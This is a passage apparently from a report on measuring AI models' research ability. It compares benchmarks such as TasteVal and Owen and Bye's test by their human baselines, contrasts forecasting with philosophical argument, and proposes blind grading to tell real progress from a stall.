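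| Kirgis and colleagues | After the authors review the work | The authors' verdict | Papers submitted to a leading conference | Level |
| Baig and colleagues | After researchers compare proposals | Agreement with researchers | Other experienced researchers | Level |

Models seem to struggle more because success is hard to define than because feedback is slow. They now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters, even though a forecast may take months to check. They still do worse than people on short philosophical arguments, which an expert can rate in 5 to 15 minutes. Forecasting is only one example, though, and developers can test a forecasting system on thousands of similar questions, which they can't do for many research questions.

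Much of the contrast between *TasteVal* and Owen and Bye's test comes from the human work each uses for comparison. Both give numerical feedback on AI research. But *TasteVal* compares a model with the best of a few experts who had 40 hours of computing each, while Owen and Bye compare it with an idea that had already succeeded. Researchers try many training methods, and the ones that work are more likely to be published, so a typical expert given the same 3,000 hours might also fall well short of the published method. Owen and Bye's result shows that the models didn't match a successful human invention, but not that they did worse than a typical expert would have.

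Finding out whether models have stalled on the least checkable tasks would require grading their work repeatedly by the same standard. Graders may become stricter as they get used to better work, which could make steady progress look like a stall. METR could guard against this by mixing last year's AI-designed tests with this year's and having its staff grade them all without knowing which model designed each one.
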